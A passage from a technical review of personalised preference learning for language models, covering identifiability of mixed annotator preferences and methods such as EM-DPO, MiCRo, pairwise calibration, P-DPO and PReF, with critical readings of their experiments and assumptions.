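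The positive result for three or more responses comes from a theorem that Fox and colleagues published in economics in 2012. It concerns a population in which each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and response, such as relevance or style. Each person has their own weights, and the probability of choosing a response is e^reward divided by the sum of e^reward over all the options. The distribution of weights in the population is then identifiable if four conditions hold:

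- Each choice is between at least three responses.
- The features of every response vary over an open set that contains zero, so the data includes small changes in every direction.
- People's weights are independent of the features of the responses they see.
- The absolute moments of the distribution are finite and satisfy the Carleman condition, Σ m_l^(−1/l) = ∞, where m_l is the average of the l-th power of the length of the weight vector. This stops the moments from growing too fast, and normal, uniform and exponential distributions all satisfy it.

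Each person needs to choose only once, and only their favourite has to be recorded. But the theorem assumes infinitely many people and gives no sample size that would be enough in practice. The independence condition can easily fail when users write their own prompts. For example, programmers may ask different questions from novelists and also want shorter answers. Nobody has a complete list of the features that matter in a language model's responses.

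Collecting many comparisons from each person is an alternative to three-way choices. Chidambaram and colleagues show that a person's choice probabilities determine their weights if the compared pairs differ in enough independent ways. More features require more comparisons, and each probability has to be estimated from actual choices. Three-way choices are therefore essential only when each person supplies very little data.

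Some developers may already have the information they need. For example, each ranking OpenAI collected for InstructGPT includes a favourite out of at least four responses. Splitting the rankings into unconnected pairs discards that information.

### Sorting annotators with EM-DPO

Chidambaram and colleagues turn these ideas into a training method called EM-DPO. It is based on expectation-maximisation, a standard way of fitting a model when part of the data is missing. Here the missing part is each annotator's type. The method doesn't need to know anything about the annotators, but it does need to know which choices came from the same person. It works as follows:

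1. Choose a number of types, K, and make one copy of the supervised model for each. A rough grouping of annotators gives the copies different starting points. Without it, they would all receive the same training and stay identical.
2. For each annotator, calculate the probability of belonging to each type. This is proportional to the type's estimated share of the population, multiplied by the probability that the type's policy gives to every choice the annotator made.
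3. Set each type's share to the average of these probabilities over all annotators.
4. Train each policy with DPO on everyone's choices, weighting each annotator's choices by the probability that they belong to that type.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4. The experiments used five rounds.

Suppose 70% of people belong to a type that picks the short answer 90% of the time, the other 30% belong to a type that picks it 10% of the time, and the two policies have already learned these choice rates. Someone who picks the long answer once has a 79% probability of belonging to the second type (0.27/0.34). If they pick it three times out of three, the probability rises to 99.7%. Their choices then train almost only the second policy, where the majority's choices hardly oppose them. With a single choice per person, the sorting is less certain, so more of the opposing signals mix.

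The method also works with a favourite chosen from three or more responses. The loss then raises the chosen response relative to all the rejected ones together.

The main experiments used Mistral 7B and simulated users. One experiment drew on survey answers from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. Its 1,500 training users each answered 32 questions according to their country's distribution of opinions. For each country, the researchers picked the trained policy that gave that country's choices the largest average margin.

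EM-DPO's margins averaged 1.38 across the four countries, against 1.03 for ordinary DPO. Its average accuracy was 73.5%, against 73.0% for ordinary DPO and 74.0% for policies trained with country labels. Even knowing every user's country therefore raised accuracy by only about one point over ordinary DPO. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that EM-DPO's large margins may reflect hidden structure within the countries, but that seems unlikely because the simulation drew each user's answers from the national distribution, so users from the same country had no lasting differences.

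The second experiment tested the theory more directly, using phrases from a personality questionnaire and three invented personalities, two of which had exactly opposite tastes. Each simulated person made only one choice, from either two or three phrases.

| Accuracy | First personality (30%) | Its opposite (30%) | Third personality (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with true types and more data | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |
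| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Ordinary DPO | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |

With two options, EM-DPO did little better than chance on the opposed personalities, as the theory predicts. Adding a third option helped, but most of the gap to the version given the true types remained. Part of the gain may come simply from the extra information in a three-way choice. Ordinary DPO beat both versions of EM-DPO on the third personality, so the claim that three-way EM-DPO was the most accurate throughout is too strong.

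### Combining the policies

A developer who can't tell which type a new user belongs to needs a single policy for all types. Chidambaram and colleagues choose the policy that minimises the largest regret of any type. A type's regret is the average reward it would get from its own policy minus the average reward it gets from the shared one. The subtraction cancels the unknown constant in each type's rewards.

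The practical version starts by giving all types equal weight. It trains a policy with weighted DPO, measures each type's regret, increases the weight of the types with the most regret, and trains again. The experiments used 20 rounds.

| Largest regret | Survey answers | Personalities |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum-regret policy | 1.73 | 3.44 |
| Ordinary DPO | 3.18 | 4.14 |
| Random choice among the policies | 3.54 | 6.26 |

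The minimum-regret policy did best on both datasets, but its regret was measured on the groups that EM-DPO inferred. EM-DPO inferred four groups in the personality data, which had only three personalities. If the inferred groups are wrong, low regret doesn't show that the policy serves the real groups well.

The rule also ignores group size. In the 70/30 population, without the penalty for leaving the reference policy, it would give each answer half the time. That protects the minority, but on average only half of all users would get the length they want.

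### Using the prompt to separate preferences

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, try to separate preferences without knowing which choices came from the same person. They train several reward models together with a small network, called a router, that estimates from the prompt how much weight each reward model should have. The predicted probability of a choice is the weighted average of the reward models' Bradley-Terry probabilities.

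They motivate this with a theorem that a single Bradley-Terry model has irreducible error in a mixed population, however flexible its reward function. The printed bound grows with the variance of the groups' reward gaps. It can't hold for arbitrarily large gaps, because a model that always predicts 50% has a loss of about 0.69 however large the gaps are. A similar bound does hold if it uses the variance of the groups' choice probabilities instead.

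In the 70/30 population, the lowest loss a single model can reach is about 0.64, while a model given each person's type can reach 0.33. A mixture that isn't given the types can't reach 0.33 either, because 66% is already the best prediction for anonymous votes on this pair. A mixture helps only if something else, such as the prompt, gives a clue to who is choosing or what they want.

MiCRo's reward models are small additions to a frozen 3-billion-parameter model. After the first round of training, the router learns from 50 examples per criterion, each with a description of what the user wants, such as clear and easy instructions. For each example, the method lowers the weight of the reward models that predicted the choice badly and trains the router to reproduce the new weights.

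The groups in the tests were rating criteria, not people. One dataset, RPR, has nine criteria, including clarity, scientific rigour and humour. The training data left out pairs on which all the criteria agreed, so the criteria conflict more than in ordinary data. ARMO, a larger model with 8 billion parameters, had learned from more than 500,000 detailed ratings.

| Accuracy on RPR | Clarity | Scientific rigour | Factual accuracy | Humour | Average of all nine |
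|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 47% | 33% | 42% | 88% | 66% |
| MiCRo with context | 92% | 81% | 86% | 91% | 82% |
| ARMO | 91% | 94% | 90% | 95% | 84% |

The single model did worse than chance on three of these criteria, so pooling had reversed some of the preferences. MiCRo recovered them without losing accuracy on humour. One of its reward models scored 100% on clarity and 35% on humour, while another scored 38% and 96%, so they had learned different things. Shen and colleagues also report a 78% average in this test for a mixture with fixed weights. However, that mixture's nine scores are identical to those they report for a fixed-weight mixture trained on a different dataset, so they may have been copied by mistake.

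The advantage was much smaller with broader training data. With a general collection of about 700,000 training comparisons, MiCRo averaged 81.1% on RPR, compared with 80.0% for a single reward model and 79.0% for a mixture with fixed weights.

### Reproducing the vote shares

A developer may not need to find the true groups if the aim is only to preserve the range of opinion. Infinitely many mixtures can produce the same vote shares, so Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, look for any small set of reward functions that reproduces those shares. If 66% of annotators prefer the short answer, reward functions with 66% of the total weight should score it higher. The paper calls this pairwise calibration. The developer can then train a separate policy on each reward function. A system can show users several policies' answers, let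 them pick a policy, or draw one at random according to its weight.

The theory assumes that every annotator has fixed preferences, so each reward function always ranks a given pair the same way. Noise-robust training makes the opposite assumption. If all annotators belonged to one type and each picked the short answer 66% of the time, the theory would represent the other 34% of votes as a group that prefers long answers.

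Finding a set of reward functions that matches every share exactly is computationally hard, even for a single prompt, but an approximate match needs only a few. If we drew k annotators at random and used their preferences, the average squared error would be at most 1/(4k). Twenty-five reward functions could therefore keep the typical error to about 10 percentage points, however large the population is. Such a set exists, but training may not find it.

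Halpern and colleagues also prove that developers can remove extreme reward functions with only a limited loss of calibration. But they measure extremeness by how often a reward function disagrees with the population, so a consistent minority can count as extreme. If 90% of people always prefer short answers and 10% always prefer long ones, the minority's reward function disagrees with a random person 90% of the time, compared with 10% for the majority's. A developer could remove the minority's reward function and stay within the theorem's limits.

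To build a set, the method trains one reward model on the vote shares, trains the next on the remaining error, and adjusts the weights after each addition. The experiments used Llama-3-8B and four datasets, three of them with votes from human annotators. The average number of votes per pair ranged from 3.5 to 10 across the datasets. The method needs more than one vote per pair, and even four votes give only a rough estimate of the share. If the true share is 66%, the standard error with four votes is about 24 percentage points.

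Sets of two to four reward models matched held-out votes better than the best possible single reward function that always picks one side, and improvements levelled off at around six models. That single function is a weak baseline, however, because it can predict only vote shares of 0% or 100%. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model can predict a share such as 66%, so the result doesn't show that several reward models predict vote shares better than one ordinary model.

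The researchers also had the reward models in each set rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts. The rankings differed, so the models weren't copies of each other. But as Halpern and colleagues point out, a set that matches people's votes on pairs can still get their favourites among three or more responses wrong. For example, the 70/30 population and the one with 60% indifferent people have identical vote shares on every pair, but 10% of the first would choose the medium answer, compared with 24% of the second.

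### Whether the groups are real people

The evidence is weak that any of these methods finds real groups of people. EM-DPO's users were simulated, MiCRo's groups were rating criteria, and pairwise calibration doesn't try to recover groups. People may not fall into a few fixed types. Halpern and colleagues cite evidence that annotators who match on every recorded characteristic can still disagree sharply, and that preferences change with context. Chidambaram and colleagues accept that tastes probably lie on a continuous scale, but defend discrete types as a useful approximation.

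A better fit to the votes doesn't prove that extra groups are real, because they can also fit chance variation. Developers also have to choose the number of groups. Chidambaram and colleagues chose four by testing on data from each true group, which a developer who doesn't know the groups wouldn't have. Shen and colleagues found that using too many reward models did little harm in the first stage of training but made the router harder to train. They also warn that a reward model trained this way may pick up harmful preferences, so a group the method finds isn't necessarily one a developer should serve.

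A more convincing test would sort real people using some of their choices and then predict the rest. In the 70/30 population, a pooled model can correctly predict at most 66% of individual choices between the short and long answers. A model that had correctly identified everyone's type could reach 90%. If everyone belonged to a single type, sorting people would leave the figure at 66%. The test requires an anonymous number linking each person's choices, but no names or demographic details.

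## Training with comparisons labelled by user

An anonymous number on each comparison also allows a more direct remedy than sorting people into types. Developers can give the number to the model as part of its input, so that the policy becomes π(y | x, u), where u is the user. The margin between two responses then depends on the user, and so does the average push on it:

average push for user u = p_u − σ(h_u)

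Here p_u is the share of comparisons in which user u chooses response a over b, and h_u is the policy's margin for a over b when it responds to u. In the 70/30 population, pooled training starts with a push of 0.16 and ends at a margin of 0.66. With the user in the input, the initial push is 0.40 and the final margin is 2.20 for people who prefer the short answer, compared with −0.40 and −2.20 for people who prefer the long answer. The two groups' choices are now separate training cases, like choices about different prompts. GDPO gets a similar effect by adding a belief to the input.

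Training with comparisons labelled by user works only if some of the model's parameters depend on the user. In a simplified model, each person's margin is the sum of a shared part and a personal part, both starting at zero. If one person chooses the short answer and another the long one, the shared part receives updates of +0.5 and −0.5, which cancel. The first person's personal part rises by 0.5 and the second person's falls by 0.5. If both had chosen the short answer, the shared part would have risen by 1. Training therefore accumulates agreement in the shared part and keeps disagreement in the personal parts.

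*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes what a system gains by knowing the user. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other, a system that can't tell the two groups apart will disappoint people about half the time, whether it always gives the first answer or alternates between the answers. A system that knows who is asking can give each person the answer they prefer.

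The gain depends on people preferring different answers. If half of a population picks the short answer 62% of the time and the other half picks it 98% of the time, a system given the user's identity will still give everyone the short answer.

### Few comparisons from each person

The simplest approach is to train a separate model for each user, but no user supplies enough comparisons for that. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) report in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* that a model usually needs thousands of comparisons, and a typical person in the PRISM dataset supplies about 20. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each user, the models predicted choices poorly. Practical methods therefore train most of the model on comparisons from all users and fit only a small part to each user.

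Barreto and colleagues analyse how a developer should spend a fixed labelling budget. Suppose m people each supply n comparisons. With many people, their bound on the gap between a fixed model's loss on this data and its loss on the whole population is roughly proportional to

√((W/n + B) / m)

W is how much the loss varies across one person's comparisons, averaged over people, and B is how much the average loss varies from person to person. More comparisons from the same people reduce only the W term. If W and B are equal, the bound for 1,000 comparisons from ten people is about seven times as large as the bound for one comparison from each of 1,000 people.

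The bound is smallest when every comparison comes from a different person, but such data is bad for learning individual tastes. The bound describes how well the data represents a population, while personal parameters have to be estimated from each person's own choices. Chidambaram and colleagues proved that if each person makes only one choice between two responses, it is impossible even to tell which types of user exist. A developer needs many people for the shared part of the model and several choices from each of them for the personal part.

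Barreto and colleagues also show that a model may need more data if it distinguishes between users. If all users agree, the extra flexibility can't improve the best achievable prediction.

### A personal input for DPO

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, adapt DPO to labelled comparisons. A language model turns each token of its input into a vector, called an embedding. Their method, P-DPO, gives each user ten extra vectors, which the model reads before the prompt as if they were ten more tokens. Each user's vectors are the sum of a generic set that everybody shares and a personal offset. Training adjusts both, along with the model, to minimise

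α · (DPO loss with the user's vectors) + (1 − α) · (DPO loss with the generic vectors)

The second term is ordinary pooled training, which gives the model a default for users who supplied no comparisons. The weight α sets the balance between the two terms and was 0.5 in the experiments. Another version builds each user's vectors as a weighted mixture of K shared sets, or clusters, so each user needs only K weights of their own.

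The clearest test used summaries of Reddit posts. Li and colleagues took the ten workers who had labelled the most comparisons and replaced their choices with simulated ones, so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter one. They trained a six-billion-parameter model on 23,299 comparisons, 71% of which came from the seven who preferred longer summaries.

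| Accuracy | Workers preferring long | Workers preferring short | Workers not in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 74.8% | 25.1% | 55.4% |
| P-DPO, personal offsets | 89.3% | 94.4% | 55.3% |
| P-DPO, five clusters | 89.2% | 94.8% | 54.6% |
| P-DPO, two clusters | 82.3% | 51.2% | 55.0% |

Ordinary DPO followed the majority, but not very well. Its scores for the two groups add up to almost exactly 100%, as they should when one policy ranks similar pairs for people with opposite tastes. Always ranking the longer summary first would have been right on 69% of the ten workers' test comparisons, while DPO was right on only 59%. A weakened average update would produce such a shortfall, though the experiment can't rule out other causes. P-DPO raised the majority's score too, by more than 14 points.

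The two-cluster result is odd because the population had only two tastes, so two clusters should have been enough to represent it. Training probably failed to divide the population correctly. Removing the generic half of the loss raised accuracy on the ten workers from 91.0% to 93.5%, but accuracy on new workers then fluctuated wildly during training.

When Li and colleagues asked the P-DPO model to write summaries, it produced empty ones for the three simulated workers who preferred short summaries. They count this as correct, because these workers always choose the shorter summary and the shortest possible summary is empty. The training data contained no empty summaries, so the model had extended the rule beyond its examples.

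The result is good evidence that P-DPO can separate two opposed preferences, but an empty summary is useless to a reader. The simulated workers chose consistently and by length alone, so the data never showed that a summary could be too short. The model that turned almost every word into a heading had the same problem of a preference with no limit. A more realistic test would need workers who dislike summaries that leave out the point of the post. The ten workers also supplied an average of more than 2,000 comparisons each, about a hundred times as many as a typical person in PRISM.

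Li and colleagues also tested P-DPO on PRISM, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Both P-DPO and ordinary DPO received a text description of each user, so any advantage had to come from preferences that the description missed. In comparisons scored by a judge model, P-DPO won 64.5% of the time with personal offsets and 65.8% with 100 clusters. These figures come from only 76 responses, so their standard error is more than five points, and a tie counts as a win for both sides. Ten of the 20 test users were new to the model and had no personal vectors, so P-DPO could not have learned from their choices. A version of P-DPO without the text descriptions won 51.3% of the time with the same 20 users and 65.4% in a larger test with 70.

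### Shared features with personal weights

P-DPO leaves the model to work out how personal vectors should change its responses. A more structured approach treats each user's reward as a weighted sum of shared features, as in the theorem of Fox and colleagues:

r_u(x, y) = ⟨w_u, φ(x, y)⟩

where φ(x, y) lists the response's features, w_u lists the user's weights, and the angle brackets stand for the weighted sum. A negative weight means that the user dislikes the feature. The theorem takes the features as known, but here training learns φ and the weights together from everyone's comparisons.

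Opposed users can help each other in this model. Suppose the features are brevity and friendliness, and users compare a blunt short answer with a friendly long one. The short answer is one point higher on brevity and one point lower on friendliness, but the model hasn't learned this yet and gives both answers the same score on each feature. One person weights brevity at 2 and friendliness at 1. Their reward gap is 2 − 1 = 1, so they choose the short answer 73% of the time. Another person weights brevity at −2 and friendliness at 1. Their gap is −2 − 1 = −3, so they choose the short answer 5% of the time.

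The push on each feature is p_u − σ(h_u), as before, multiplied by the person's weight for that feature. The table shows the pushes on the difference between the short and long answers.

| | Brevity | Friendliness | Single pooled reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person (2, 1) | +0.46 | +0.23 | +0.23 |
| Second person (−2, 1) | +0.91 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| Total | +1.37 | −0.22 | −0.22 |

In a pooled reward model, the two people's choices partly cancel, and the model learns only that the long answer is somewhat better. With personal weights, both people's choices train the model to rate the short answer as briefer. The second person's choice of the long answer supports this rating because their weight on brevity is negative. The combined training signal for friendliness is smaller but has the right sign.

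The example treats the users' weights as known. In practice, the model has to learn them from the same comparisons, and many combinations of features and weights fit equally well. For example, reversing the sign of a feature and of every user's weight for it changes no prediction. If all the weights start at zero, the features get no gradient, and if they all start equal and positive, the opposing choices again cancel at first.

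Shenfeld and colleagues' method, PReF, arranges the choices in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. It starts from a singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main patterns in a table, and then improves the fit through training, with a penalty on large weights. Without the decomposition, results varied much more between training runs.

The table is informative only if several people have judged the same pair, and most datasets lack that overlap. PRISM's design prevents it. To create the overlap, Shenfeld and colleagues had language models simulate PRISM users, which gave them 50 preferences per prompt. They call collecting a real dataset of this kind an important next step.

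Barreto and colleagues use the same formula without the decomposition. They learn the features during ordinary reward-model training, then freeze them and fit only the weights for each new user. They report that their method's advantage over a reward model without personal weights grows with the number of people in the data and how much they disagree.

LoRe, another method from 2025, treats each user's reward as a weighted average of several basic reward functions. The weights can't be negative, so a function that rewards brevity can't also represent users who dislike it. LoRe needs a second function that rewards length, and data from one group then improves reward estimates for the other mainly through the underlying network they share.

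### Learning a new user's weights

Once the features are fixed, only a new user's weights are unknown, and a small logistic regression can estimate them. Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit from using more than about six features on PRISM when they had 40 choices from each user. Their method also selects which pairs of responses to show the user. After each answer, it picks the pair for which the user's choice is least certain, given the answers so far. With 15 pairs selected this way, it predicted choices as well as it did with more than 40 random pairs.

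In a test of the method, 28 volunteers each compared two responses for 30 prompts. The first 15 choices set the volunteer's weights and the last 15 tested the result, though the volunteers did not know this. In the last 15, one response came from GPT-4o and the other was a version of it adapted to the volunteer. Volunteers preferred the adapted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%).

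This is some of the best evidence for personal weights, because real people judged responses written for them. The result is more impressive because the features came entirely from simulated users. However, the study didn't include a version adapted to the average volunteer, so some of the 67% could reflect changes that nearly everyone liked.

Other methods skip the regression. Variational preference learning (VPL; Poddar et al., 2024) treats a user's preferences as a hidden vector. It trains an encoder network to estimate the vector from a handful of the user's choices, and a reward model that takes the vector as an input. The models therefore need no further training for a new user. PAL, also from 2024, places users and responses in a shared space and gives a higher reward to responses closer to the user's ideal point.

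Shenfeld and colleagues compared the three methods on simulated users who each had two of 14 possible traits, such as liking concise answers.

| Answers from the new user | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| VPL | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| PAL | 56% | 59% | 61% |

VPL did as well as PReF with five answers from a user but stopped improving after ten. VPL's encoder is trained in advance to infer preferences from a few choices, so it can work well with very little data, while PReF's regression keeps improving with more. The simulation favoured PReF because the users' preferences were close to sums of separate traits. According to the paper's text, the scores are AUC, a measure of how well a model predicts choices, but according to the caption they are win rates.

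In-context learning needs no special training. It puts some of the user's earlier comparisons into the prompt, and an ordinary language model infers the user's preferences from them.

### When users' differences help

If opposed users help each other learn the features, a more varied population should make personalised training easier. In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) tries to state exactly how varied it has to be. In his model, users share features but each has their own weights on them. He measures success by regret, the reward a user loses when the system picks a response other than the best one for them.

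Suppose everyone in the data has a weight of 2 for brevity and 1 for friendliness. If the model scores a response one point too high on brevity and two points too low on friendliness, the errors cancel in everyone's reward (2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0), and no number of choices will reveal them. For people with weights of −2 and 1, the same errors lower the reward by 4, so their choices reveal the errors.

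Kang's condition requires users' weights w_u to cover every direction in the features where an error could change somebody's best response. Let g be the error in a response's features. For every alternative model that has nearly the right weights but still picks wrong responses, the average of ⟨w_u, g⟩² over users and responses must stay above some fixed positive number. The condition holds if the users' weights span the feature space.

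He proves that when the condition holds, a simple learner's total regret stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. This learner refits the model after each choice and favours the responses that look best. He also proves that when the condition fails, the regret of any learner in a broad class grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds. With a fixed dataset, the number of comparisons needed to bring expected regret below ε grows only with log(1/ε).

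These results depend on strong assumptions. They assume a fixed, finite set of users whose rewards follow the formula exactly, and a learner that always finds the best fit. They also assume that the possible parameters form a closed and bounded set, and that each user's best response beats every other by some minimum gap. The last assumption rarely holds literally, because language models can produce many responses that differ by only a word. Kang defends it as a way of ignoring differences too small for people to notice.

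The minimum gap and the bounded set may make the diversity condition redundant. An error that is invisible in every user's reward can't change any user's best response, and the gap means that a barely visible error can't either. Because the set is closed and bounded, there can't be a series of errors that become less and less visible but keep changing best responses. The model they approached would have an invisible error that changed a best response, which is impossible. The diversity condition would then always hold, and the lower bound would never apply. Kang's theorem for fixed datasets supports this reading, since it assumes only the regularity conditions, not diversity.

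Diversity has a clearer benefit for people who join later. If everyone in the training data has a weight of 2 on brevity and 1 on friendliness, the model can fit their choices without learning separate features for the two. If someone with weights of −2 and 1 joins after the features are frozen, there may be no weights on those features that describe their preferences. Training on both kinds of people would have led the model to separate brevity from friendliness, although a pooled model trained on the same mixture would have given brevity almost no weight.

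Kang simulated ten users and ten features, with one run at each of three settings. Regret accumulated early and then almost stopped growing, as the theory predicts. In simulations with fixed datasets, regret fell roughly exponentially as the number of comparisons grew, for populations of 10, 50 and 100 users. Every simulated population was diverse, so the results don't test whether diversity is necessary. The three runs also lasted 400,000 rounds, or about 40,000 choices per user.

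### Comparing rewards within a group

A similar problem occurs in reinforcement learning. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, the model writes several responses to a prompt and receives a reward for each. Training makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. Each response is compared with the average rather than with a single rejected response, so the result depends on which rewards are averaged.

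Suppose one group of users gives two responses rewards of 8 and 9, and a less generous group gives two others 2 and 3. The overall average is 5.5, so both of the first group's responses are above average and both of the second group's are below it, including the one the second group preferred. P-GRPO, a 2026 method, instead compares each reward with the average for its preference group. Those averages are 8.5 and 2.5, so each group's better response gets a positive update.

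This removes differences in how generously groups score, but not conflicts over the same response. If one group likes a short answer and the other dislikes it, the two updates still oppose each other unless the policy is also conditioned on which group the response is for.

### Why personalised models sometimes lose

Most of the results so far come from people who were proposing a method. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested several of these methods under the same conditions and found that an ordinary pooled reward model often did better. Their TL;DR test uses the Reddit summaries, with users split between two styles. Pref-LaMP, which they built, pairs researchers' abstracts with the titles those researchers gave them. All the accuracy figures are for users outside the main training data.

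| | TL;DR | PRISM | Pref-LaMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training users | 10 | 1,232 | 485 |
| Comparisons per training user | 2,097 | 22 | 49 |
| Comparisons per new user | 100 | 15 | 49 |
| Pooled reward model | 73.7% | 77.9% | 85.0% |
| LoRe | 82.6% | 66.0% | 65.6% |
| PAL | 87.0% | 70.7% | 53.8% |
| PReF | 65.3% | 74.3% | 51.5% |
| VPL | 68.7% | 68.4% | 43.6% |

On TL;DR, two of the four personalised methods in the table clearly beat the pooled model. On PRISM, all four scored below it when tested on one comparison per user. The gap was smaller when Rezk and colleagues used all the test comparisons from new users, with the pooled model scoring 64.5% and the best personalised method 62.7%. On Pref-LaMP, a variant of LoRe with a different training schedule matched the pooled model at 85.0%.

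Rezk and colleagues attribute the conflict with earlier claims to released code that doesn't reproduce the published results, a lack of comparisons with pooled models, and the use of different datasets in different papers. These are plausible reasons to distrust some of the earlier results, but they don't explain why personalisation worked on one dataset and failed on the others.

The amount of data per person fits the pattern better than a shortage of diversity does. A shortage of diversity is an unlikely explanation because PRISM's participants come from 75 countries, while the TL;DR test has ten training users and two styles. If the two responses in a pair typically differ by about one unit on each feature, the features vary independently, and choices are fairly even, then the standard error of a weight estimated from n choices is about 2/√n. This is 0.2 for a new TL;DR user with 100 comparisons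 and more than 0.5 for a new PRISM user with 15, even if the method could learn from all 15. If people's weights typically differ from the average by less than the standard error, using the average for everybody gives better predictions than using each person's own estimate.

A well-designed method should fall back on the average when it has little data on a user. P-DPO can do this, because a user with no offset gets the generic vectors. PReF's penalty pulls a new user's weights towards zero, so the model represents that user as indifferent rather than typical. Some of the losses on PRISM may therefore come from a poor fallback rather than a lack of real differences between people.

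PReF also lacked the data it was designed for, in which many users rate the same pairs. Shenfeld and colleagues had added simulated judgments to PRISM to create this overlap, and their method then clearly beat a pooled model. Rezk and colleagues also changed PReF's architecture and starting point so that it could score a single response. Neither study establishes how PReF would perform on overlapping choices from real people.

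The tests also differ in how personal the preferences are. In Pref-LaMP, the chosen title is the one the author gave the paper, and the rejected title belongs to a paper on a similar subject. Someone who has read the abstract has a good chance of picking the right title without knowing the author's style, so a pooled model's 85% accuracy is weak evidence about whether authors differ. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) is designed to test individual preferences. The best general model it tests, Gemini-3-Flash, scores below 76% in every domain, while the near-perfect oracle score shows that much better predictions are possible.

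### From predicting choices to writing responses

Predicting a user's choices is useful only if it helps the system write better responses for them. Since training a separate policy for every user costs too much, Rezk and colleagues used reward-guided decoding. At each step, the language model generates several candidate tokens, and the system picks the one with the highest score, which is the token's log-probability plus a multiple of the personal reward. The reward model therefore has to score unfinished responses, although it was usually trained on complete ones.

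Accuracy in predicting choices was a poor guide to how well this method performed at writing titles. On Pref-LaMP, the pooled reward model was 19 points more accurate than LoRe at predicting choices. But when each guided a 7-billion-parameter model, the generated titles were about equally close to the authors' real titles, scoring 45.96 and 45.97 on ROUGE-1, a measure of shared words. The same model scored 45.46 without guidance. P-DPO, which needs no separate reward model, ranked 77.6% of title pairs correctly, but the titles it wrote scored only 40.65, compared with 40.32 for an unguided half-billion-parameter model.

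Judging a method by its own reward model hides this failure. The pooled reward model scored the responses it had guided above unguided ones in 99.9% of cases, when the actual improvement was half a ROUGE point. Shenfeld and colleagues' test avoids this problem because the volunteers whose preferences the system had learned also judged the results.

In-context learning did best with the larger models. When Rezk and colleagues put eight of an author's most relevant earlier comparisons into the prompt, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 48.90, about three points more than with any reward model. The half-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower with the examples than without them, so the method seems to need a model that can use its context. Shared words are a crude measure of whether a title suits its author, and writing titles is a narrow task. Still, a developer whose users supply only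 a few comparisons each should probably try in-context learning before training a personalised reward model.

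## Choosing comparisons that carry a user's preferences

Knowing who made a choice helps only if the two responses differ in something that person cares about. Suppose someone who wants short answers sees two answers to the coffee question, each a page long. The developer learns nothing about length from their choice, because length is the same in both answers and cancels out of the contrastive signal. If 70% of a population want short answers and 30% want long ones, both groups would choose between these two answers in the same way, so labelling the choices by user would not separate the groups.

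A developer learns little about a person's preferences from comparing answers that differ only slightly. Suppose the person picks a short answer over a long one 90% of the time, which is a reward gap of 2.2 under the Bradley-Terry model. If two answers differ by only a tenth as much in length, the gap is 0.22 and the person picks the shorter one 55% of the time. The information in one choice about the person's weight on brevity is p(1 − p) times the square of the difference in length, where p is the probability of picking the shorter answer. A developer would therefore need about 36 times as many of the closer comparisons to estimate the weight equally well.

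### The gain from a single comparison

Many developers have only texts that a user has written, with no recorded choices, so they have to build the pairs themselves. Jin and colleagues derive a rule for this, called GAP-DPO. They start from a utility q(y), which scores how well response y suits the user, and aim to raise the average utility of the policy's responses.

The gradient of that average is the average of q(y) · ∇ log π(y | x, u) over the policy's responses. A DPO step moves the parameters along β · σ(−h) · (g_a − g_b), where g_a and g_b are the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen response a and the rejected response b. For a small step, the change in average utility is the step size times the dot product of the utility gradient and the DPO direction, so the sign of the dot product determines whether the step helps or harms the user.

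Nobody can average over every possible response, so Jin and colleagues estimate the utility gradient from the pair itself, as half of q(a)g_a + q(b)g_b. The dot product is then

(β/2) · σ(−h) · [q(a)‖g_a‖² − q(b)‖g_b‖² − (q(a) − q(b))⟨g_a, g_b⟩]

where ‖g‖² is the squared length of a gradient and ⟨g_a, g_b⟩ is the dot product of the two gradients. If the gradients are at right angles, the last term disappears. If they also have the same length, and training has just begun so that σ(−h) is 0.5 for every pair, what remains is

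gain ≈ constant × (q(a) − q(b))

The best pair is then the one with the largest utility gap. The three-answer model is small enough for an exact check. If the user gives the short answer a utility of 1 and the other two answers 0, a DPO step with the short answer chosen and the long one rejected raises average utility from 0.333 to 0.350. A step with the long answer chosen and the dry-cleaner answer rejected leaves average utility almost unchanged.

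### Are the assumptions reasonable?

If the gradients have equal length but an angle θ between them, the bracket becomes a constant times (1 − cos θ)(q(a) − q(b)). This always has the same sign as the utility gap, so the gradients don't have to be at right angles, but the angle does change the size of the gain. Two responses to the same prompt can share most of their content, and a pair with a cosine of 0.9 would give only a tenth of the gain of a pair at right angles with the same utility gap. Ranking pairs by utility gap alone ignores this difference. Jin and colleagues rely on earlier work for the claim that the cosines are low, and they do not measure the cosines themselves.

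The assumption that the gradients have equal length is harder to defend. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so a long response often has a larger gradient than a short one. Suppose the short answer has a utility of 0.6 and a squared gradient length of 1, the long answer has a utility of 0.3 and a squared gradient length of 4, and the gradients are at right angles. The bracket is then 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so the formula predicts that preferring the short answer would harm a user who likes it better.

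That prediction is an artefact of estimating the gradient from two responses. Subtracting 0.3 from every utility changes neither the user's preferences nor the true gradient, but changes the bracket to +0.3. The simplified rule avoids the problem because it uses only the utility gap, but the derivation does little to justify it when the responses differ greatly in length.

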